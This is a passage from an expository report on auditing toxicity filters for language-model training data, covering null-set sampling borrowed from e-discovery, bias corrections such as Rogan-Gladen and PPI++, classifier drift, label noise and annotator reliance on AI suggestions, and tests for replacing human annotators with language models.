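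An auditor can also hide known toxic documents in the corpus, much as Godey and colleagues hid benchmark questions, and count how many the filter catches. If it catches all of 300 hidden documents, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%. This bound applies only to documents like the hidden ones, so a test with 300 openly abusive comments would not show whether the filter catches politely worded toxic ones. Random sampling of the unflagged documents takes a lot of work because it has to cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought to look for.

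### Sampling the discard pile in lawsuits

Lawyers have argued for years about how to check for documents that a search missed. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, known as responsive documents. Companies often use classifiers to find them among millions of files. The documents the search leaves out are called the discard pile, or null set.

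*A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in Washington, DC. Both sides had agreed to check a random sample of the documents marked non-responsive. The plaintiffs also wanted to check a sample of those marked responsive, but the court refused because this "cannot identify whether documents are missing from a production." It would only reveal documents handed over unnecessarily, which the rules allow. The same reasoning applies to the SafeLM audit, although someone auditing a dataset also needs the classifier's precision to estimate the total.

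Courts don't always require this kind of check. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a case in which the court did not make LinkedIn disclose estimates of what its AI review had missed, partly because LinkedIn had already met the agreed disclosure requirements. In the case described in eDiscovery Law's *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the defendants offered to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing, but the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search had not returned. A random sample can reveal gaps that nobody suspects. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the use of random sampling.

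Lawyers call the share of discarded documents that are responsive the elusion rate. It is easy to misread, and *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, shows this with an example. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.) Of a million documents, 100,000 are responsive. The review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are responsive, and discards 900,000. An elusion rate of 5% sounds low, but 5% of 900,000 is 45,000 missed documents, so recall is only 55%.

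The elusion rate becomes more misleading as the content gets rarer. In the invented corpus it is 0.01%, and it would still be below 0.1% if the classifier found only 10% of the toxic documents instead of 90%. To calculate recall, an auditor also needs to know how many toxic documents the classifier found. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, therefore recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well as the null set.

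The usual sample sizes are also too small for rare content. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. In the invented corpus, two percent of the unflagged documents is almost 20 million, twenty times the number of toxic documents in the whole corpus. Even if people found nothing toxic in 2,399 unflagged documents, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 1.2 million misses.

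Grossman and Cormack argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Another common sample size is 385, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall with that margin takes 385 responsive documents rather than 385 documents in total. A simple random sample of the invented corpus would need about 385,000 documents to include that many toxic ones.

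Some legal teams stop searching once a sample of the unreviewed documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample to train the classifier further, continue the review and later draw another sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes the result look better than it is, because the process tends to stop at a lucky sample. If the true share of misses is exactly at the 3/n limit, a single sample has a 5% chance of containing none. If the auditor can draw up to five samples and the classifier doesn't improve, the chance that at least one contains none is 23%. A developer could produce the same false reassurance by repeating an audit and publishing only the one that found nothing.

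Auditors can also borrow a safeguard from legal practice by hiding earlier classifications from the people who label the documents. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* describes a court order for an antitrust case about the chicken industry. The order combines 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 500 that they marked non-responsive and 2,000 that the classifier excluded from review. An expert then labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people who knew the answer. In a toxicity audit, labelers who knew which documents were unflagged might read them less carefully and overlook the rare toxic one.

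The plaintiffs' third request in the 2026 case was for a sample of the documents that the defendants had excluded before the review began. The court accepted that responsive documents could be among them. It refused only because it saw no need to repeat the sampling of that group that the parties had already agreed to do before the review.

An audit of training data can have a similar gap if it covers only the last stage of a filter. Grossman and Cormack explain that when a search has several stages, its overall recall is the product of the recalls at each stage. Three stages with recalls of 70%, 80% and 75% find only 42% of the relevant documents. In the milder version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, the classifier is never run on the 375 million documents that the keyword list lets through. If the list caught 70% of the unwanted web pages and the classifier recognized 95% of those, the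 filter would remove about 67% of all the unwanted pages, but an audit of the classifier alone would report 95%.

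## When does a correction stop being valid?

A correction uses a classifier's errors on human-labeled documents to adjust a figure for a larger collection. It stops being valid when the classifier errs differently on the larger collection than on the labeled documents. The formulas return an estimate and a margin of error either way, with no sign that the correction is invalid.

### Error rates measured on other text

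The Rogan-Gladen estimator lets an auditor reuse a recall and a false positive rate from an earlier study. Suppose an auditor tested the classifier from the invented corpus on news articles and found a false positive rate of 1.0%. The auditor now uses that figure for forum posts, where the rate is really 1.2%. Recall is 90% on both, and 0.1% of the posts are toxic. The classifier flags 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.012 = 1.289% of the posts, so the estimate is

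(1.289% − 1.0%) / 0.89 = 0.32%

which is more than three times the true share. If the rate on forum posts were 0.8% instead, the estimate would be −0.12%.

A short derivation shows where the error comes from. Let F and J be the false positive rate and Youden's J on the old text, and let ΔF and ΔR be the amounts by which the false positive rate and the recall are higher on the new text. If a share π of the new text is toxic, then

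flagged share = F + π × J + (1 − π) × ΔF + π × ΔR

Subtracting F and dividing by J gives

estimate = π + [(1 − π) × ΔF + π × ΔR] / J

Everything after the first π is error, and scoring more documents doesn't reduce it. Dividing by J makes it larger. When the toxic share rises by one point, the flagged share rises by only J points, so the estimator multiplies every change in the flagged share by 1/J, including changes caused by different error rates. A 0.2-point mismatch in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by 0.22 points when J is 0.89 and by a full point when J is 0.2. For rare content, a mismatch in recall matters much less. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, an estimate of 0.1% would fall only to 0.07%.

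Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the human labels still come from other text. In the earlier sample of 2,000 documents, 5% were toxic and the classifier flagged 6.0%. In a new corpus where 10% of documents are toxic, the classifier would flag 9.4%. If an auditor reused the earlier labels for this corpus, PPI++ with its weight of 0.57 would give an estimate of only 6.9%. Getting the true 10% requires the Rogan-Gladen weight of 1/J, or 1.48. Fiedler proves that any method that takes its error measurements from other data has to divide by J.

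Corrections are especially likely to fail when comparing models. Fiedler simulated a judge that marked the answers of two models whose accuracies differed by 5 percentage points, and corrected both models' scores with the same error rates. The bias grew as the difference between the judge's J for the two models increased. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained fairly stable.

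The same thing happened with real answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, without seeing their final answers. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers only. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Math (true difference +0.3) |
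|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, or 22 points behind with a second judge. Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. By the formula above, this mismatch should lower Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 52 points too low.

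In biology, the PPI++ estimate of the difference had the right sign but was too large. The experiment used a single random split of 717 questions, so the overestimate may be partly due to chance.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction, and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that sharing a correction was risky. In math, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still failed, so passing the check does not guarantee that a shared correction will work. The check also needs human labels for both models, which reduces the saving from sharing.

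For rare content, an auditor should compare false positive rates directly, because the corrected estimate can be far off even when J barely changes. In the forum example, J is 0.890 on news and 0.888 on forum posts, but the estimate is three times too high. Comparing the rates takes many labels. With 2,000 harmless forum posts, the margin of error on a rate of 1.2% is ±0.48 points, more than twice the difference that caused the overestimate. Narrowing it to ±0.1 points takes about 46,000 posts.

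The reliable remedy is to label a random sample of the new corpus and use PPI++. An auditor who can't do that could at least report a range. If the false positive rate on forum posts might be between 0.8% and 1.2%, a flagged share of 1.289% is consistent with a toxic share between 0.10% and 0.55%.

### New sources, prompts and versions

A correction can also go out of date, even if its error rates were measured on the right corpus. Suppose a corpus is half news and half forum posts, and the classifier's false positive rate on it is 1.1%. In the next crawl, forum posts make up 80% of the text, and the rate rises to 1.16%. An auditor who kept the old rate would report that the toxic share had risen from 0.1% to 0.17%, although it hadn't changed. An auditor who measures the error rates separately for each source can avoid this mistake by recalculating the average for the new mixture, but will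 need new labels for any source that hasn't been sampled.

When a language model does the labeling, its prompt is part of the classifier. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small Llama model decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct, and changed only the four worked examples in its prompt. On one set of 200 answers, people accepted 56.5%. The model accepted 55.5% when two of the examples were acceptances and two were rejections, but 86.0% when three were acceptances. On a second dataset, the model's acceptance rate with three acceptances in the prompt was 19.5 percentage points above the human rate. Using three rejections instead did not cause a matching drop on either dataset.

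Their counts show that a correction based on error rates from one prompt can fail with another. With the balanced prompt, the judge wrongly accepted 46.0% of the bad answers, and J was 0.17. Using these error rates to correct the judge's 86.0% acceptance rate with the other prompt gives (86.0% − 46.0%) / 0.168, an estimate that 238% of the answers are correct. A smaller change would have produced a wrong figure that looked plausible. J was 0.18 with the other prompt, so comparing J would not have revealed the problem here either. The evidence on the cause is weaker, because only one set of examples had more acceptances than rejections, and it also covered a different mix of question types.

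Companies that host a classifier can change it without telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues had used to filter C4. They rescored about 99,000 prompts from a popular toxicity benchmark. Perspective had rated 21,744 of them toxic by 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. When they rescored stored outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a benchmark then about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity.

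The newer version may well have been more accurate. But an auditor who used the same error rates for both, with a J of 0.8, would report that toxicity had fallen by almost 13 points in texts that hadn't changed.

Human labels remain usable when a classifier changes. The auditor only has to run the new version on the documents people have already labeled and measure its errors again. To detect unannounced updates, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the earlier models need rescoring too.

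This remedy will soon be impossible for Perspective, because nobody will be able to measure its errors on newly labeled text once the service closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that had used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that had used it to evaluate language models.

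Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study how it behaved on those datasets, but applying the resulting error rates to other text would repeat the mistake in the forum example. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or models with public weights and a fixed version. OpenAI's hosted moderation service doesn't meet that standard, because the model behind its "latest" label may change.

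### Opposite errors in two languages

A corrected figure can be right for a whole corpus and wrong for every language in it. Among the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, one found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Another found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in this invented corpus with equal amounts of text in two languages:

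| | Language A | Language B | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True toxic share | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Flagged share | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Average human-minus-classifier difference | −2 points | +2 points | 0 |

Using PPI, the auditor finds an average difference of zero and correctly reports 3% for the whole corpus. If the auditor applied the same correction to each language, language A would still appear five times as toxic as language B.

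Correcting each language with its own human labels removes the false difference but takes more labels. If the classifier catches 80% of the toxic documents in language A, 1,000 labels in that language give a margin of error of ±1.1 points. Dividing 2,000 labels among 20 languages would leave 100 for each and widen the margin for language A to ±3.5 points, which is larger than the toxic share.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes using the labels from all the groups to learn how the classifier's scores relate to human labels, then choosing the PPI++ weight separately for each group. Pooling the labels can make the estimates more precise, and the correction within each group is meant to keep them valid even if the relationship learned from all the groups fits that group badly.

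Multicalibration adjusts the scores themselves. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the documents that score 0.3 are toxic. This can be true overall even if the share is 10% in one language and 50% in another. Scores are multicalibrated if they are calibrated within many groups at once, such as every language and every source:

average of (human label − score) ≈ 0, for every group and every band of scores

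If this holds for a group, the group's average score is close to the share of it that is toxic. The usual procedure is to find a group and a score band where the average error is large, shift those scores, and repeat until no large error remains.

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to language models that predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. These judges may favor the answer they see first, the longer answer, or answers from their own model family. CaLLM takes the judge's stated confidence and an embedding of the two answers, and uses human-labeled comparisons to learn where the confidence is too high or too low. It can find groups that nobody has named in advance, as long as the embedding captures the pattern of errors.

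On five datasets, the method reduced the worst calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Specifying which groups to check reduced the length error by about another third on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

The method worked best with many human labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its scores are distributed like those of the whole dataset, the paper's formula gives a limit on the group's average error that is ten times as loose as the limit for the whole dataset. According to the paper, groups missing from the human-labeled data may get no protection.

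Auditing rare toxic text would be harder than these tests, because a small language might have only a handful of toxic examples to learn from. PPI++ could still use the adjusted scores as the classifier's predictions, with a separate human-labeled sample to measure the remaining errors.

### Conclusions drawn from classifier labels

Correcting the published share of toxic data doesn't correct the individual labels. If other researchers later use those labels to compare sources or authors, their comparisons will still contain the labeling errors.

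Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from model labels with the result from human labels.

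| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the small Llama model but produced just as many false ones. Both produced more false differences than random labels did, which suggests that their errors varied systematically between the groups.

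These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Some of the disagreements also came from borderline results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the usual limit for significance, the models' labels produced a false difference almost 70% of the time, but a new set of human-labeled texts might also have led to a different conclusion. Even so, on one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still had an overall risk of 16%.

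A dishonest researcher could produce many more false positives by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

Errors have a different effect when the label is the explanatory variable, for example when researchers ask whether toxic posts get more replies. If the classifier's errors have nothing to do with the number of replies, then

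observed difference = true difference × (precision − toxic share of unflagged documents)

In the 2,000-document example, the multiplier is 0.583 − 0.016 = 0.57. If toxic posts got 40 more replies than harmless ones, flagged posts would get only about 23 more than unflagged ones. In the invented corpus, where precision is 8.3%, the difference would shrink to about 3.

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) found that measurement error had shrunk the estimated effects in a study of speeches. The original analysis had reported that speeches with language closer to women's topics received fewer reactions. After correction for the error, most of the effects were 50–100% larger.

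False alarms cause most of the shrinkage in the two examples above, but misses can matter more. In the application in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false alarms did not reduce it. The paper recommends that people check both flagged and unflagged items without knowing their outcomes. Otherwise, someone who expected toxic posts to attract replies might be more likely to label a post toxic after seeing that it had many replies.

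Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, can correct such analyses. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels, including this method and confidence-driven inference, in which people label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong. Both methods reduced false differences to about the intended rate, but they also increased the share of real differences missed, by up to 60 percentage points.

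Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did little to reduce false differences, which still appeared 30–40% of the time. This is unsurprising, since 100 human labels in a set of 10,000 leave 99% of the model's labels unchanged. Using only the 100 human labels gave a false difference about 10% of the time.

Much of the increase in missed differences comes from using margins of error that reflect the actual uncertainty. Suppose 5% of one group's documents and 7% of another's are toxic, and people label 500 from each. With the human labels alone, a standard test would detect the difference 26% of the time. Adding a classifier with a sample efficiency factor of 1.6 would raise this to 39%. Even with the classifier, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,400 labels per group.

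Choosing a different correction formula is unlikely to remove this tradeoff. For a simple average, PPI and design-based supervised learning differ only slightly in how they remove bias, as *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains. Probability scores also improve precision in regressions, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

Stronger assumptions can narrow the intervals further. In simulations with 50 human labels, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared PPI with a statistical model of correlated errors in a language model's repeated answers. Both methods had almost no bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time. The statistical model's intervals were 26–47% narrower, but the simulated data came from that model. Its intervals could be misleading if real data violated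 its assumptions, which PPI doesn't make.

Baumann and colleagues recommend using only human labels when a false discovery would be worse than a missed effect, and considering a mix of human and model labels when a missed effect would be worse. In an audit for harmful content, missing a real difference may well be the more serious error. An auditor who finds no significant difference between two sources should therefore also publish the interval, since an interval from −1 to +5 points doesn't show that the sources are equally toxic. Publishing the human labels and each document's chance of selection would also let other researchers correct their own analyses.

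## What if the human labels are wrong?

Every correction described so far moves the estimate toward the share of documents that annotators call toxic. If the annotators make mistakes, that share may be far from the true one.

Suppose the people who label the invented corpus find 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly mark 0.2% of the harmless ones. They are right about 99.8% of documents, but the share they call toxic is

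0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.002 = 0.29%

or almost three times the true 0.1%. PPI and PPI++ therefore both settle near 0.29%, whichever classifier the auditor uses. Collecting more labels only narrows the interval around the wrong value:

| Human labels | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05% to 0.53% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.18% to 0.40% | No |
| 100,000 | 0.26% to 0.32% | No |

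As with a classifier, the bias is the false alarms minus the misses, here 0.20% − 0.01% = 0.19 percentage points. The two would cancel only if annotators who miss 10% of the toxic documents wrongly marked just one harmless document in 10,000. With their original error rates, the annotators would still give a good estimate for more common content. If 5% of the documents were toxic, the estimate from their labels would be 4.7%.

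Wrong human labels also make it harder to find the toxic documents a classifier missed. If an auditor had people read 30,000 unflagged documents, about three of them toxic, the readers would label those three as toxic along with about 60 harmless ones.

### Careless errors

Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, is a common source of human labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a labeling project there that asked workers for a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. The team checked every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, even though the project admitted only workers with approval rates of at least 97%. The main reasons were that the explanation was meaningless or the worker had obviously copied and pasted it. Some of the rejected labels may have been correct, but a team that collected only labels would have been much less likely to notice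 the problem.

Careless errors don't cancel out when the content is rare. If annotators labeled 1% of the documents in the invented corpus by flipping a coin and the rest perfectly, the estimated toxic share would rise by 0.5 percentage points to 0.6%, six times the true share. In a collection where half of the documents were toxic, the same coin flips would not bias the estimate.

### Disagreement about what counts as toxic

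Careful annotators can also disagree. Some disagreements come from error, as when annotators who don't know African American English mistake it for abuse, but others reflect different standards.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The raters' agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four language models agreed with the whole pool about as well as a typical rater did. The team then repeated the comparison within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Some failures are likely by chance when a model has to pass 13 tests, but all three failing in the same group is notable.

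When annotators have different standards, the toxic share depends on how the auditor combines their labels. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain 5% of the documents toxic, and everyone agrees that the rest are harmless. Averaging individual labels gives a toxic share of 2%. A majority vote of three random annotators gives 1.8%, and a majority vote of a very large panel gives zero. Each figure is correct under its own definition of the toxic share.

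Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how much this choice can matter. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to estimate how much rarer personal attacks were among logged-in editors. A separate panel of crowd workers supplied the reference labels. The odds of an attack were 22% as high for logged-in editors as for others when the panel's majority vote counted as the truth, and 33% as high when the truth was the share of the panel that saw an attack. An analysis based on one crowd worker's label per comment gave intervals that contained the 33% figure 98% of the time and never contained the 22% figure. An auditor therefore has to define what counts as the truth before anyone can say whether the labels are wrong.

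### Annotators who see or use an AI's answer

The most damaging errors are those that annotators take from the classifier. Suppose annotators copy the classifier's answer for a share c of the documents and label the rest correctly. The average human label is then

c × flagged share + (1 − c) × true share

and the human-minus-classifier difference shrinks to (1 − c) times its proper size. The correction removes only that fraction of the classifier's error. The table applies this to the invented corpus, with PPI and 10,000 human labels.

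| Answers copied | Average human-minus-classifier difference | PPI estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.99 points | 0.10% | ±0.20 points |
| 50% | −0.49 points | 0.59% | ±0.14 points |
| 80% | −0.20 points | 0.89% | ±0.09 points |
| All | 0 | 1.09% | 0 |

As the estimate gets worse, the margin gets narrower and the classifier looks better. With 80% copying, the classifier's sample efficiency factor would appear to be 5.3 instead of 1.08. The usual checks would therefore encourage the auditor to trust the result.

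In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing an AI model's suggestions affects human labels, using 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five workers labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. The unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Those who saw the suggestions chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

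When the workers labeled with suggestions, GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers hadn't changed. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 occurrences to 19. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

The experiment shows that the new labels were no longer an independent check on GPT-4. They weren't necessarily worse, because these themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people had overlooked. Experts might be harder to sway than crowd workers, and a clearer task might leave less room for influence.

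Annotators may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize scientific abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% for a summarization task. Asking workers not to use language models and making copying harder cut the share by about half.

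Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language model use. More projects could have been affected, since the signs are unreliable. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to answer parts of the survey itself. By contrast, a study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating such data. Two of the people who ran that study work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants.

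These studies mostly concern written answers. A chatbot saves less effort when the task is to click yes or no, so fewer annotators may use one, but those who do are harder to detect because their answers contain no writing style. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much workers agree with one another beyond what a language model's labels would explain. Workers who only copy the model show no extra agreement.

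When the auditor controls the labeling software, a simpler precaution is to hide the model's labels until annotators have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. The model found some examples that people had missed, so a second look can be worthwhile. But a statistical correction should use the annotators' first labels, or labels from an expert who hasn't seen the model's answer. The SafeLM audit had no independent labels of this kind, because Claude supplied all of its second ratings.

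### Several labels per document

A majority vote works very well if annotators make independent errors. With three annotators like those in the first example, recall rises from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate falls from 0.2% to about 0.001%. The estimate is then 0.098%, which is very close to the true rate.

But annotators often misread the same documents, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. If half of each annotator's false alarms come from documents that everyone misreads, the majority vote still wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless documents. The estimate is then about 0.2%, twice the true share, and adding annotators would not help.

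*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a correction that needs no error-free labels. It combines at least three imperfect labels for each document, which can come from people or from different language models. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters' errors are independent. Egami and Shin relax this assumption by also accounting for the document's features, for example through an embedding. Their correction therefore allows for all raters doing badly on sarcastic posts, as long as the embedding captures sarcasm.

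The method gave valid intervals in their simulations and also did well on real data where the assumption held only approximately. They provide tests that can reveal some violations. The assumption is still strong for toxicity audits, because language models share many errors and nobody knows whether an embedding captures all their causes. The method is most useful when reliable labels can't be obtained.

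### Expert review of some labels

Chew and Williams use a small number of expert labels to correct a larger number of ordinary ones. Their method extends design-based supervised learning:

1. A classifier scores every document in the corpus.
2. Two annotators label each document in a random sample.
3. An expert labels a random part of that sample. Documents on which the annotators disagree can have a higher chance of going to the expert, but the others need some chance too.
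4. A model learns to predict the expert's label from the classifier's score, the annotators' labels and other properties of the document.
5. The formula for samples with unequal probabilities then gives each document in the sample a corrected human label, with this prediction in place of the classifier's label and the expert's label in place of the human one.
6. The corrected labels replace the human labels in ordinary design-based supervised learning.

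The prediction cancels out on average, as the classifier's label does in PPI, so the result is unbiased even if the annotators are biased or all make the same mistakes.

In simulated regressions, treating the two annotators' majority label as correct gave 95% intervals that never contained the true value, while the new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Using only the expert labels was equally valid but less precise. Adding the ordinary labels to the expert ones reduced the typical error by 17% when the annotators and classifier were good, by 10% in a more realistic case, and by almost nothing when they were poor. It reduced the error by 15% on the Wikipedia comments.

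The method assumes that the expert is right, or that the auditor accepts the expert's labels as the definition of toxicity. When Chew and Williams simulated an expert who mislabeled 5% of the items, and erred more often on one kind of item than another, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time.

When the content is rare, an expert can remove most of the error in a little time. Out of 100,000 random documents from the invented corpus, annotators would mark about 290 as toxic, but only 90 of those would actually be toxic. An expert who read only those 290 would lower the estimate from 0.29% to 0.09%. The ten toxic documents that the annotators missed would be as hard to find as the classifier's misses, because they make up only about one in 10,000 of the remaining documents.

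### Can a language model replace an annotator?

Developers who find human labels slow or unreliable may want a language model to take over. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for deciding when this is justified. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random items, usually 50 to 100.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, count how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
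3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model. It is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every person, with an adjustment for running several tests.
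6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but success varied within a task. In ratings of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on questions about color and did poorly on those about shape.

The basic test is too easy to pass when one label is rare. Suppose three people agree perfectly on 100 documents, five of which are toxic, and a program labels every document "harmless". The program does at least as well as each person on 95 documents, while each person does at least as well as the program on all 100. The gap of 5 points is significantly smaller than the 10-point allowance, so the program passes without finding any of the toxic documents. A toxicity audit would need the modification that Calderon and colleagues suggest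 for unbalanced labels.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which large labeling projects rarely arrange. Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the original test, remove this requirement in their AltRA-Test:

1. Draw a random sample of the labeled items, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate the agreement among them, corrected for chance.
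3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate the agreement again.
4. Add an allowance to the second figure equal to 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panel's agreement has to be above 0.56.
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panel meets the standard in at least about 95% of the rounds.

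The program that always answers "harmless" would fail this version if the sample included some toxic documents. When the people agree perfectly, the allowance is zero, and the program's misses lower the agreement. But 100 random documents from the invented corpus would usually include no toxic ones.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Every model tested on sentiment in restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a hate speech dataset. A model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so the team recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

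A model that passes the test agrees with the annotators about as well as another annotator would, but the annotators may still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels in fixed categories, the best possible model under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people. A model would also pass more easily if the annotators had copied its answers.

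A pass also doesn't make the model's totals unbiased. A model with the same recall and false positive rate as the annotators in the first example would give a toxic share of 0.29%. The average difference between the human and model labels would be zero, so PPI would leave that figure unchanged.

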